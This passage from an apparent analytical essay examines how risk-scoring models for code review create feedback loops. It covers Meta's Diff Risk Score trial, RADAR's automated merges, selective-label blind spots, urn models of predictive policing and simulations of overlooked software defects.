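Doctors have the same difficulty with models that predict which patients will become ill. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that developers fit such a model to data from patients whose treatment didn't depend on it. If doctors then use the model to find and effectively treat high-risk patients, some of the predicted illnesses never happen, and the predictions may become inaccurate. The model may still be right about what would have happened without the treatment.

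A fall in measured performance can therefore be a good sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that worse *discrimination*, the ability to rank people who will have the outcome above those who won't, may indicate that using the model has helped. In the invented team, flagged changes account for 23% of traced incidents when reviewers catch 80% of defects, but only 7% when they catch 95%. We would expect 10% from random flagging, so better reviewing makes the score look worse than chance when it is judged by incidents.

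A model can also appear accurate because people acted on its predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. Doctors offer a blood-oxygenating machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. The death appears to confirm the prediction. When the developers update the model, they include deaths that its earlier predictions helped cause.

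Other researchers have studied what happens when this cycle repeats. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, Perdomo and colleagues ask when a model's performance stabilizes over successive deployments. Liley and colleagues study both the stability of a repeatedly updated model and its effect on outcomes. In both cases, the developers fit each new version to data from a period when people were already acting on the previous one. In code triage, reviewing a change predicted to be risky tends to make the prediction wrong, whereas in the intensive care example, withholding treatment makes a prediction of a poor outcome come true.

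### An extra reviewer for Meta's riskiest changes

Paraspatki and colleagues tested the effect of acting on a high score in a randomised trial, which avoids comparing risky changes with safe ones. For five weeks, they took changes from the riskiest 5% by Diff Risk Score, excluding configuration changes, and randomly assigned each to a group using its identification number. The 7,981 changes in the control group went through ordinary review. The 7,813 in the treatment group each got the extra reviewer, chosen by software, and a dialogue box that prompted authors for a reason if they tried to land the change with its warning unresolved.

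The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher in the treatment group in relative terms. For example, if the share had been 20% in the control group, it would have been about 22% in the treatment group. Reviewers wrote 9% more long comments, authors produced 4.9% more versions, and the time from publishing a change to landing it rose by only 0.45%.

The 9.56% measures a change in the score, not in the number of defects. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a model's output and that a lower score may not mean fewer incidents. Engineers submitting changes also had a reason to lower the score, because a code change that fell below the threshold no longer needed the extra reviewer's approval. Some may have made the code safer, while others may have altered whatever affected the score, and the trial provided no way to distinguish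 these cases. If the calculation left out abandoned changes, the rise in abandonments could also have increased the share even if nobody improved any code.

A second trial makes it less likely that the extra reviewer's expertise explains the lower scores. It ran for two weeks on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. Both groups had the extra reviewer and the warning dialogue box, and differed only in how the software chose the reviewer. Reviewers chosen by the new method commented 9.94% more and accepted 7.77% more changes, but final scores did not detectably differ. The warning may have influenced the score more than the choice of reviewer did. The trial was also only a third the size of the first, so it could have missed a small effect.

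Counting incidents would have answered the more important question, but it would have taken a much larger trial. Abreu and colleagues' results for the score suggest that perhaps 1% of the changes it ranks as riskiest cause a severe incident. At that rate, each group in the first trial would have had about 80 incidents. A true reduction of 10% would mean eight fewer, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The trial is good evidence that the intervention made people review and revise risky changes more, but we don't know whether it prevented any outages.

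### RADAR's low revert and incident rates

Adams and colleagues report that the changes RADAR handles have one-third the revert rate of other changes at Meta and one-fiftieth the incident rate. The same changes therefore look much safer when measured by incidents than by reverts. RADAR's changes have about 17 times as many reverts per incident as other changes. Adams and colleagues do not explain this difference. Perhaps RADAR's mistakes are usually minor, or engineers may undo a bot's work more readily than a colleague's.

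RADAR handles easier changes, so neither figure shows that automated review is safer than human review. Selection alone can create a large difference. The invented team's flagged changes are defective 13.5 times as often as its unflagged ones before any review, and RADAR applies several filters besides the score. To qualify as a source, a RACER runbook must have had no incidents in the previous 60 days, few reverts and few rejections by people, and Meta can permanently block one that causes an incident. This is sensible, but it means that the incident rate partly reflects the removal of bad sources after their first failure.

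The choice of denominator also makes RADAR's rates look lower. Adams and colleagues divide by the 535,290 changes that RADAR assessed, not the 331,720 that it landed, but a change that never lands cannot fail in production. If all the reverts and incidents came from landed changes, and the rates for other changes already count only those that landed, dividing by landed changes would make RADAR's revert rate about 54% of the rate for other changes and its incident rate about 1/31 of the rate for other changes. This correction narrows the difference in reverts but leaves most of the difference in incidents.

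Some incidents may not have appeared yet. Adams and colleagues give no dates, but RADAR processed 25,000 changes on its busiest day, and at that rate it would process the whole sample in about three weeks. If many of the changes came late in the study, slow-acting faults in them had little time to cause a failure.

The authors acknowledge most of these limits, including that the comparison is not causal, that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and that its eligibility rules changed during the rollout. They are less cautious in claiming that loosening the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% did not reduce safety. They support this claim with the same overall rates of one-third and one-fiftieth. Because they do not give separate rates for before and after the switch, the total could hide a later rise in incidents.

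The low incident rate is still important evidence. If other changes cause incidents at the rate Liu and colleagues reported, about two in a thousand, RADAR's rate implies roughly 20 incidents among the changes it assessed, compared with more than 1,000 at the ordinary rate. Most of the other changes had also been through human review, which should have lowered their incident rate and made it harder for RADAR's rate to be lower still.

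RADAR's landed changes also avoid the distortion that affects flagged ones. Most reached production without a person reading them first, so their incidents come close to showing what happens without review. Adams and colleagues add that experts examined every incident by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. The paper doesn't describe how the experts decided, but hindsight would probably have pushed them towards the opposite conclusion, because faults tend to seem obvious to people who already know what went wrong.

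The evidence therefore supports merging changes of this kind without human review if the aim is to avoid serious incidents, at least at a company with Meta's testing and staged releases. It does not show how many smaller defects those changes contain, because nobody reviewed a sample of them. It also does not justify extending the policy to the changes that RADAR now sends to human reviewers. Even a low incident rate among those changes would be a poor guide to that decision, because human review may be keeping the rate low.

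## How retraining can turn missing labels into blind spots

A team that retrains its risk score on incomplete records may pass the gaps on to the next version. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a model's decisions shape the data from which engineers build its successor. In code triage, the fear is that the loop leaves *blind spots*: kinds of change whose true risk is high, whose score is low, and whose error the collected data does not reveal. The argument for expecting them has four premises:

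1. People find defects mainly in the changes they read.
2. Defects in unread changes seldom come to light in any other way.
3. When engineers train the next model, they count unread changes as clean or leave them out.
4. The next model decides which changes people read.

If all four are true, a kind of change that the score underrates today can stay underrated through any number of retrainings.

Engineers at Pinterest designed a working system with this risk in mind. Their model scores new posts for low quality, sends the high scorers to human reviewers and passes the rest, which get labels mainly when someone audits a sample. In *PinSieve*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that retraining on whatever labels come back can amplify blind spots, though they offer this as a reason for their design and not as a measured result. A better model can also leave fewer labels for training the next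 one. Of the ambiguous posts it handles, their new model passes 42% without review, compared with about 20% for the old model.

### Two equally risky areas of code

Suppose the invented team has two areas of code, payments and reporting. Each receives 1,000 changes a month, 60 of them defective. Payments once caused a bad outage, so triage flags every payments change and no reporting changes. As before, reviewers find 80% of the defects in the changes they read, and the team traces 15% of the defects that reach production.

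| | Payments (always reviewed) | Reporting (never reviewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 60 | 60 |
| Found by reviewers | 48 | 0 |
| Reach production | 12 | 60 |
| Traced after a failure | 1.8 | 9 |
| Labelled defective | 49.8 | 9 |
| Recorded defect rate | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The true defect rate is 6% in both payments and reporting. A model that can tell the two areas apart, and that treats every change not labelled defective as clean during training, will score payments more than five times as high as reporting. If the team can do 1,000 reviews a month, triage will assign them all to payments again, next month's records will look the same, and the gap will stay the same after each retraining.

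The defect rate in reporting could also rise a lot without triggering any reviews. The team learns of only 15% of the defects there, so the true rate would have to pass 33% before the recorded rate passed the 5.0% for payments.

### What could break the loop

Meta's labels come from investigated incidents, so they do not depend on a reviewer having found anything. This incident tracing is the best reason to doubt that the team finds defects mainly where people look.

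If the invented team trained on traced incidents alone, the recorded rates would be 0.18% for payments and 0.9% for reporting, because reviewers remove most of the payments defects before they can cause a failure. The next model would send reporting to review and let payments merge unread. A month later the figures would be reversed, and review would move back. Neither area would become a lasting blind spot, but review could keep leaving the riskier area. Suppose payments had 60 defects and reporting had 20. While reviewers were reading payments, the team would trace 1.8 failures there and 3 in reporting, so the next model would still move review to reporting. With an 80% catch rate, review stays in one area only if that area is more than five times as risky as the other. A longer training period would dampen these swings.

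The four-premise argument therefore applies best to teams that train on what reviewers find. It fits Meta's risk score less well, although review can still affect such a score through its inputs. Liu and colleagues mention that Meta's earlier models used the number of review comments as a predictor. A change that nobody reads gets no comments, so a model might learn to associate having no comments with the outcomes of changes that triage had let through.

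For a team that does use review findings, better tracing narrows the gap between the two areas' recorded rates. If the team traced 30% of production defects, the recorded rates would be 5.2% for payments and 1.8% for the other area. At 60%, they would be 5.5% and 3.6%. They would be equal only if the team traced every defect. Until then, a team with capacity for 1,000 reviews and a strict cut-off would keep assigning them to payments.

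Complete tracing is unlikely. Meta declares a severe incident when a core function fails without a workaround, when many customers report the same critical problem, or when the fault seriously affects areas such as privacy or billing. A defect that makes a page slightly slower would normally get no label. Other defects surface too late. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes research by Cabral, Minku and colleagues in which defects took between one day and more than 11 years to be found. The typical delay was around 90 days or less, but that figure excludes defects that nobody found.

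Staged releases are another way to find defects in changes that nobody reviewed. Adams and colleagues describe how a change at Meta first goes to a small part of the system while engineers watch for trouble, ready to undo it. But when engineers stop a faulty change early, they prevent the severe incident that would have given it a label. Unless the team records the early failure as a defect, the change will enter the training data as clean.

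A team could also use a scorer that never learns from the team's own labels, such as a general-purpose language model. Abreu and colleagues tested something similar when they left a language model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the numbers it produced for each change. The riskiest 10% of changes then included 22.6% of those that caused severe incidents, compared with 42.3% after they tuned the language model itself on Meta's labels. This suggests that a scorer is much worse at finding risky changes without the team's labels, but the evidence is weak because the small classifier also learned from the labels and both versions derived from Code Llama, a 2023 model. Current language models are much better at reading code. In RADAR, a language model also examines most of the changes that pass the risk score, so it may catch kinds of defects that the score underrates.

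Even then, the team would need to choose a scorer and a threshold, probably by testing them on its records. Suppose one scorer flags all payments changes and another flags all reporting changes. Each flags 60 defective changes, so they are equally good. The records contain 58.8 known defects, 49.8 of them in payments, so the payments scorer would appear to catch 85% of defects and the reporting scorer 15%. The team would choose the payments scorer and recreate the blind spot without training anything.

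The risk score may also only partly determine which changes people read. RADAR's fixed rules send some changes to a person regardless of score, and a person can reject a bot's change before it merges. These checks help only if they cover the kinds of change that the score gets wrong. For example, a rule that requires people to read all financial-reporting code doesn't help the team learn whether automated dead-code removal is safe.

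### Counting unread changes as clean, or leaving them out

Research on predicting defective changes usually counts a change as clean if no defect is found in it during a waiting period, as *IRJIT* (2022) does. *Software Defect Prediction by Online Learning Considering Defect Overlooking* (2023) points out the danger in software testing, where developers write fewer tests for modules that a model predicts are clean, so they can miss defects and wrongly record those modules as clean.

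Counting changes with no known defect as clean lowers scores. The recorded defect rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of defects that the team learns of, which is 83% in payments and 15% in reporting. More data does not help, because every month adds another 991 reporting changes that the training set counts as clean, 51 of which are defective.

If the team leaves unread changes out instead, the model learns only from payments and has to extrapolate to reporting. This may do no harm if changes in the two areas look alike and the model does not use the area as an input. It will then score reporting changes at about 5%, close to their true rate, so some of them would go to review and the team would start to learn about them directly. But the team would also have to leave out the nine traced defects in reporting. If it kept them while dropping the other 991 changes, every reporting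 change in the training data would be defective.

Leaving unread changes out of the training data becomes harmful when the model extrapolates badly. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how large the error can be. It builds on a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues about models that change the population they make predictions about, as a lending model might by leading applicants to change their behaviour. The theorem shows that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the population reacts mildly enough and the training objective is well behaved, but it assumes that developers observe every outcome. The paper gives a case in which retraining on only the observed outcomes goes wrong even though the population never reacts.

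In code review terms, their example has two kinds of change. Small edits, with *x* = −1, make up 90% of changes, and large edits, with *x* = 1, make up the other 10%. Every change is defective. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can range from 0 to a fixed limit *B*. It estimates the probability of a defect as σ(θ*x*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), a function that turns any number into a probability. People review a change if the model gives it at least a 50% chance of being defective, which happens when θ*x* is at least 0.

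Training picks the θ that minimises the average *loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. If the team knew the truth about every change, the average loss would be:

0.9 × ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × ln(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this expression is σ(θ) − 0.1. When θ is 0 or more, σ(θ) is at least 0.5, so the slope is positive and the loss is smallest at θ = 0. The model then gives both kinds of change a 50% chance of being defective, and people review all of them.

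If the team starts with any θ above 0, small edits get a negative score and merge unread, so the team gets labels only for large ones. The loss on large edits is ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling as θ rises, so training raises θ to its limit, *B*. If *B* is 5, the new model gives large edits a 99.3% chance of being defective and small edits a 0.7% chance, even though every small edit is defective. A single round of retraining on the observed cases has produced the answer furthest from the one complete data would give, and further rounds don't change it.

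The example is deliberately extreme. The model has no adjustable baseline, so it cannot give both kinds of change a high score and can do no better than 50% even with complete data. A model with a baseline could score both kinds correctly, but training on the labels for large edits would not ensure that it did. The example proves that leaving out unread changes is not always safe, but it doesn't show how often this causes trouble in practice. As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues propose training the model against the worst plausible values of the missing labels.

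### Why review corrects only one kind of mistake

Reviewers document false alarms but not the defects in changes they never read. Retraining can therefore lower scores that were too high, but the reviews provide no evidence for raising scores that were too low. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in a proposed AI design where a predictor chooses which actions go ahead. If the predictor scores an action too low, the action does not happen, so nothing corrects the score.

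Because of this asymmetry, bad luck alone can create a blind spot. Suppose engineers submit one kind of change 20 times a month, and each has a 10% chance of being defective. Reviewers catch 80% of defects, so each change has an 8% chance of producing a finding. The chance that a month produces no findings is 0.92^20, or about 19%. A model trained only on that month could score these changes as safe and stop flagging them. Over a year of monthly retraining, the chance of at least one such month is about 92%. A safe kind of change can also have an unlucky month, for instance if a reviewer reports a problem that isn't there, but reviewers then keep reading those changes, so the score can recover.

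Training on a longer history makes this much less likely. Over a year, the team would review 240 changes of this kind, and the chance of finding no defects in any of them is negligible. Meta's engineers have trained their models on a year or more of history. But this protection weakens once a kind of change drops below the threshold for another reason, such as a new model design. Its reviewed examples then gradually leave the training period, and unreviewed ones that count as clean replace them.

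### An urn model of predictive policing

The best-known mathematical account of such a loop comes from predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated drug policing in Oakland, California, and found that PredPol, a commercial system, would keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using a simple model of balls in an urn.

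One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood, and the number of balls of each colour represents the crime recorded there. Each morning, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B, the officer adds a new ball of that neighbourhood's colour to the urn.

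If crime is equally common in both places, the urn's proportions settle at a random value rather than reliably at half each. Which values are likely depends on the number of balls at the start. With ten of each colour, the long-run share for A falls between about 39% and 61% in roughly two cases out of three.

If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets all the patrols. With *n*_A and *n*_B balls in the urn, the probability that the next new ball belongs to A is:

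*n*_A λ_A / (*n*_A λ_A + *n*_B λ_B)

Officers can find crime only where they patrol, and patrols are assigned by drawing balls from the urn, so the formula multiplies each area's crime rate by its number of balls in the urn. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the ratio of B balls to A balls is always 1.1 times as high among new balls as in the urn. B's share therefore keeps rising towards 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime.

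This result describes the long run, which may be very long. With these rates and ten balls of each colour, A's pile would have to grow about a thousandfold before B's was twice its size, which would take nearly 300,000 daily patrols on average. Larger differences between the rates and faster removal of old records shorten this time. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and removed each ball with a probability of 1% a round so that old records faded. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first neighbourhood's share of patrols converged to 100%, although its proper share was 56.7%.

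### Why residents' reports weaken the loop

Police also learn about crime when residents call them. Ensign and colleagues call these *reported* incidents, as opposed to the *discovered* incidents that officers find on patrol. Reports come from both neighbourhoods every day, wherever the officer goes. Let *w* be the weight that the system gives to reports, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to discoveries. A's long-run share of patrols, *s*, is then the point at which A's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

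*s* = [(1 − *w*) λ_A *s* + *w* λ_A] / [(1 − *w*)(λ_A *s* + λ_B(1 − *s*)) + *w*(λ_A + λ_B)]

For crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, this gives:

| Weight on residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

Neighbourhood A's true share of crime is 47.6%. Even a small weight on reports prevents neighbourhood B from receiving every patrol, and a weight of one-half removes most of the error. But A's share of patrols matches its share of crime exactly only if the system ignores what officers discover, because discoveries favour the neighbourhood with more patrols.

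These figures assume that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that dropped this assumption. The models predicted fewer crime hotspots in districts where victims rarely went to the police, regardless of how much crime those districts had.

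Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If patrols go to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time, the system should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. In the urn model, this cancels the advantage of the neighbourhood with more patrols, and the shares converge to their true values. They tested a version on PredPol, retraining the software each simulated day on the previous 180 days of data. The corrected predictions fluctuated around the true rates, while the uncorrected ones varied wildly between runs and did not approach them. The method cannot help with a neighbourhood that officers never visit, because there are no discoveries to keep or discard.

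### Where code triage differs from policing

In code triage, review findings correspond to the crimes officers discover, and traced incidents to the crimes residents report. Incidents are traced more often in some parts of the code than in others, just as crimes are reported more often in some districts. A payment service that sets off an alarm when it fails is like a district where victims call the police, while faults in a nightly job whose output nobody checks may never be recorded.

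But the urn model picks neighbourhoods at random, so the officer always has some chance of visiting each one. If crime rates are equal and residents report some crimes, patrols eventually split evenly. If the invented team divided its 1,000 reviews in proportion to the latest month's labels, payments would get 85% of them next month, then 74%, then 67%, approaching 50%. With a strict threshold, payments gets 100% every month. A threshold can therefore sustain a blind spot under conditions where it would disappear in Ensign and colleagues' model.

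A simulation by Chapman and colleagues, which Semsar and colleagues describe, is closer to triage with a cut-off. It spread crime at random, with no real hotspots, and sent police only to the ten regions that PredPol ranked highest. Hotspots appeared within 48 days, but not when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues point out that the limited number of patrols, rather than the prediction model, may have caused the hotspots. If so, a team that can review only a small share of its changes has the same problem whichever model it uses.

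Code review also prevents failures, whereas patrols in the urn model don't affect how much crime residents report. Traced incidents therefore come disproportionately from unread code, and this draws attention back to that code.

The aims also differ. Ensign and colleagues want each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime. A team that wants to catch as many defects as possible should spend its reviews where they find the most, even if that means spending all of them on the slightly riskier area. The danger of this is that the team will not notice if the neglected area becomes the riskier one, or was from the start.

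A software team may also find it hard to guess which code its feedback loop will neglect. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that feedback increased bias there too, but unlike in the Oakland study, it sent more officers to White neighbourhoods in some cases. Simple hotspot maps had similar problems to the predictive software. The direction of the bias depended on the records and the method.

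### RADAR's track-record rule

RADAR's rule for admitting runbooks could create a feedback loop even if no model is retrained. To qualify, a runbook for Meta's coding agent needs a clean 60-day record, which includes a low rate of rejections by people. Once it qualifies, many of its changes merge without anyone reading them. People then have fewer chances to reject its changes, and the lack of rejections can help it stay qualified.

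Suppose a runbook submits 1,000 changes in 60 days, and people read them all and reject 50, or 5%. The runbook then qualifies to have changes merged unread, and 700 of its next 1,000 are. Meanwhile, its work gets worse, and people would reject 10% of the new changes if they read them all. If they reject 10% of the 300 they do read, that makes 30 rejections, or 3% of all 1,000 changes. The recorded rejection rate has fallen from 5% to 3%, while the true rate has doubled to 10%.

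Dividing by the 300 changes that people read would give 10% and reveal the decline. Adams and colleagues do not specify which denominator Meta uses. Even a rate based on the changes people read could mislead, because those changes failed one of RADAR's checks and may differ from the ones that passed.

The rule also corrects mistaken blocks but not mistaken admissions. Adams and colleagues note that RADAR may block one runbook because of past reverts while admitting another that makes identical edits. People read every change from the blocked runbook, so it can build a better record unless Meta has banned it permanently. The admitted runbook gets much less scrutiny, even if it qualified by luck.

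This is an inference from the published rule, and Adams and colleagues report no such failure. Incidents and reverts still count against a runbook after people stop reading its changes, and a daily limit restricts the damage it can do. RADAR's low incident rate also suggests that any decline in quality has rarely had severe consequences. Much information could still be lost, since only 59% of the coding agent's changes landed without revisions by people. Some of those revisions were probably stylistic, but when a change merges unread, there is no record of what a reviewer would have changed.

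## Experiments that measure the bias and the drift

A research group based mainly at Japanese universities has simulated this kind of loop for software testing, rather than code review, using records of real software. The group first reported a short trial in *Software Defect Prediction by Online Learning Considering Defect Overlooking* (2023). Fedorov, Yamasaki and colleagues then repeated it with more runs and settings in *Building Defect Prediction Models by Online Learning Considering Defect Overlooking* (2024).

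Both simulate a team that tests a program one *module* (a unit of source code such as a file or class) at a time. Before each test, a model predicts whether the module is defective. Testers write fewer tests for modules predicted to be clean, so some defective ones enter the training data as clean. The team refits the model after every module, so each mislabeled module can affect the next prediction. Light testing corresponds to merging without review in code triage.

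### Retraining after every module

The researchers used published records of three open-source projects, which list the modules that really were defective. The last three columns show how well the model performed when all its training labels were correct.

| Project | Modules | Defective | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1.7 | 745 | 166 (22.3%) | 72.0% | 46.3% | 0.74 |
| Prop 6 | 660 | 66 (10.0%) | 55.2% | 17.8% | 0.63 |
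| Synapse 1.2 | 256 | 86 (33.6%) | 65.8% | 56.1% | 0.70 |

*Recall* is the share of defective modules that the model predicts to be defective. *Precision* is the share of its "defective" predictions that are right. *AUC* ("area under the curve") measures ranking as the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen defective module higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

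The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements of a module, chosen from a set of 20, and converts the total into a probability. In the 2023 trial it started with no data, so the team treated the first module as defective. The order of testing affects what the model learns, so the researchers shuffled the modules ten times and averaged the results. When testers overlooked 80% of the defects in modules predicted clean, AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.56 for Ant, from 0.63 to 0.53 for Prop and from 0.70 to 0.55 for Synapse. When testers overlooked all of them, AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.55, about as good as guessing.

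Fedorov and colleagues varied the chance of overlooking a defect from 20% to 100% and averaged the results over 40 shuffles. They also assumed that testers miss 20% of the defects in modules predicted defective, because a Japanese industry survey had found that integration testing misses about 17%. The table shows how far recall and AUC fell below their values with correct labels.

| Chance of overlooking a defect in a module predicted clean | Fall in recall, in points (Ant / Prop / Synapse) | Fall in AUC (Ant / Prop / Synapse) |
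|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 / 2.6 / 4.3 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.02 |
| 40% | 5.2 / 6.1 / 9.2 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.03 |
| 60% | 11.8 / 12.5 / 15.8 | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.05 |
| 80% | 20.6 / 23.9 / 28.7 | 0.05 / 0.06 / 0.08 |
| 100% | 65.7 / 53.4 / 56.6 | 0.22 / 0.13 / 0.17 |

At 20%, testers miss the same share of defects whatever the model predicted, so the missing labels are random noise and lower recall by only three or four points. The larger losses further down appear when the chance of missing a defect depends on the prediction. At 100%, recall for Ant drops from 72.0% to 6.3%, so the model identifies about 10 of the 166 defective modules instead of 120.

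The collapse comes as the overlooking rate rises from 80% to 100%. At 80%, one in five defects in modules predicted clean still reaches the training data, which is evidently enough to correct many of the model's mistakes. Residents' crime reports had a similar effect in the urn model of policing. The invented team traces 15% of the defects in its unflagged changes and so overlooks 85%, which is in the range where the loss grows fastest.

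At 80% overlooking, ranking suffered less in the later study than in the 2023 trial. AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.10 to 0.18, even though the later study also included defects missed in thorough testing. Fedorov and colleagues do not explain the difference. The later figures are probably more reliable because they come from 40 shuffles rather than ten, which leaves less to chance. But all three projects moved in the same direction, so chance may not be the whole explanation.

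Both papers also report a single average for the whole run. They show that the loop does damage, but not whether the damage levels off or keeps growing with each retraining.

### Why AUC can hide the loss

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two defective modules score 0.8 and 0.6, two clean ones score 0.4 and 0.2, and testers write many tests for any module that scores above 0.5. Both defective modules are above 0.5, so recall is 100%. If retraining on incomplete labels halves every score, the defective modules score 0.4 and 0.3 and the clean ones 0.2 and 0.1. AUC is still 1 because the order is the same, but recall falls to zero because no module scores above 0.5.

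Something like this probably happened in the middle rows of the table. Overlooked defects make defects look rarer than they are, so the model lowers its scores and predicts "defective" less often. For Ant, precision rose by 4.9 points at 60% overlooking and by 7.5 points at 80%, as we would expect if the model kept its highest-scoring "defective" predictions and dropped the borderline ones. An engineer who watched only AUC and precision might conclude that the model was still working well.

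How much this matters for code triage depends on the threshold. If a team always reviews the riskiest 10% of changes, a general fall in scores makes no difference, because the same changes stay at the top. The AUC column is the closer guide for that team, and it suggests a modest loss until almost no defects are found in unreviewed code. A team that uses a fixed score as its threshold has the loss of recall as well. It would also see fewer changes flagged each month and could easily mistake that for an improvement in the code.

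Ranking by percentile can still leave a blind spot, and AUC is a poor way to look for one. If 5% of all defects belong to one kind of change and retraining moves all of them to the bottom of the ranking, AUC falls by at most 0.05.

The drop in recall is visible only because the researchers had the true labels. A real team would have to calculate recall from the defects it found. Under Fedorov and colleagues' assumptions, it would find 80% of the defects in modules predicted defective and a smaller share of the others. Applying those rates to their averages for Ant gives roughly the following:

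| Chance of overlooking | True recall | Recall according to the team's own records |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 69% |
| 40% | 67% | 73% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 51% | 81% |
| 100% | 6% | 100% |

The model appears to improve as it gets worse. In the last row, the team never finds a defect that the model failed to predict, so the records contain no misses.

The papers also report F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure, but it seems unreliable when overlooking is extreme. For Ant at 100% overlooking, Fedorov and colleagues' results imply an average F1 of about 37%, even though it could not exceed 12% with an average recall of 6%. The F1 average probably leaves out runs in which the model found no defects, where F1 can be undefined.

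### Testing some "clean" modules anyway

As a remedy, Fedorov and colleagues override some of the model's early predictions, a method they call *fixed prediction*. The team treats modules predicted clean as if they had been predicted defective, and tests them thoroughly, until it has done so for 10% of all modules. After that, it follows the model's predictions. Tsunoda and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 for choosing among existing models, and the new study applied it to a model that is constantly retrained.

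Thorough testing is wasted if most of those modules really are clean, so Fedorov and colleagues add a stopping rule. Once the team has tested half its allowance, it calculates the share of overridden modules in which testers found a defect. If that share is below 25%, the team stops overriding. Otherwise, it repeats the check after each further module. With 100 modules, for example, the allowance is 10, so the first check comes after five. If testers found a defect in one of those five, the share is 20% and the team stops.

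| Overlooking | Project | Change in recall, in points: full 10% / with stopping rule | Change in precision, in points: full 10% / with stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ant | +12.2 / +7.0 | −12.0 / −6.9 |
| 60% | Prop | +11.7 / +8.6 | −3.0 / −1.5 |
| 60% | Synapse | +13.7 / +13.9 | −6.9 / −6.3 |
| 100% | Ant | +59.5 / +50.1 | +26.9 / +32.0 |
| 100% | Prop | +40.3 / +29.9 | +10.3 / +11.3 |
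| 100% | Synapse | +48.1 / +44.1 | +22.0 / +21.8 |

At 60% overlooking, the full version recovers nearly all the lost recall but lowers precision by 3 to 12 points. At 100%, it improves both recall and precision because the model it replaces was close to useless. The tradeoff is worse when overlooking is rare. At 20%, the full version raises recall by about 7 points but lowers Ant's precision by 8 points and slightly lowers AUC in all three projects.

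Some of the gain does not come from better learning. The results appear to count an overridden prediction as a "defective" prediction, so any defect in those modules raises recall immediately. For Ant at 20% overlooking, the 6.6-point gain is about 11 defective modules, and the method sends up to 74 extra modules to thorough testing. Testing could find 11 defective modules among those 74 without any improvement in the model. At 100% overlooking, however, the gain is about 99 modules, more than all the extra modules tested. Most of it must come from better predictions about modules the team did not override. This is the study's strongest evidence that a few correct labels early on can prevent the collapse.

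The stopping rule is crude because its 25% threshold applies to the share of modules predicted clean that turn out to be defective, which depends heavily on how common defects are in the project. Fedorov and colleagues describe this share as a rate of overlooking. Only 10% of Prop's modules are defective. Even if the model had picked modules at random, testers would find a defect in about 3 of the first 33, far short of 25%, so the team would almost always stop at the first check. For Prop, the rule in effect cuts the allowance from 10% to 5%. In Synapse, where a third of modules are defective, the rule should stop testing less readily, and recall falls least there.

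A software team that copied the 25% figure would stop immediately, since few teams have a defect in every fourth unflagged change. The invented team has a defect in one of every 45, so it would need a threshold that reflected its own rate. Fixed prediction also happens once, at the start of a finite list of modules. Code changes keep arriving, and a new kind of defect could appear after the team had used up its allowance.

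### Choosing among models

The same group has studied how teams can use *bandit algorithms* to choose among several finished models instead of retraining one. These algorithms choose repeatedly among options whose value can be learned only by trying them. After each test, the algorithm compares every model's prediction with the result and updates its estimate of which model is best.

Overlooked defects can make it favour the wrong model, much as the invented team's records favoured the payments scorer. If the team follows a model that wrongly predicts that a module is clean, light testing may miss the defect. The records then count that prediction as correct and another model's accurate warning as a false alarm.

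Hamamoto, Tsunoda and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Test Strategies on Online Optimization*, tried this with four ensemble models, which combine the predictions of many simpler models. They used six datasets, three from open-source projects and three from NASA. Modules predicted clean got 10%, 25% or 50% of the normal testing effort, and the researchers assumed that testers would miss 90%, 75% or 50% of the defects in them, respectively.

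The order of testing mattered. With the least effort, and with testers starting on the smallest modules, most versions of the algorithm had a lower AUC than the average of the four models, so the team would have done about as well by picking a model at random. When testers started with modules that at least one model had predicted defective, AUC was higher, at 0.655 to 0.659, against an average of about 0.641. The method overrides early "clean" predictions, so this order probably concentrates the thorough testing on modules more likely to contain defects.

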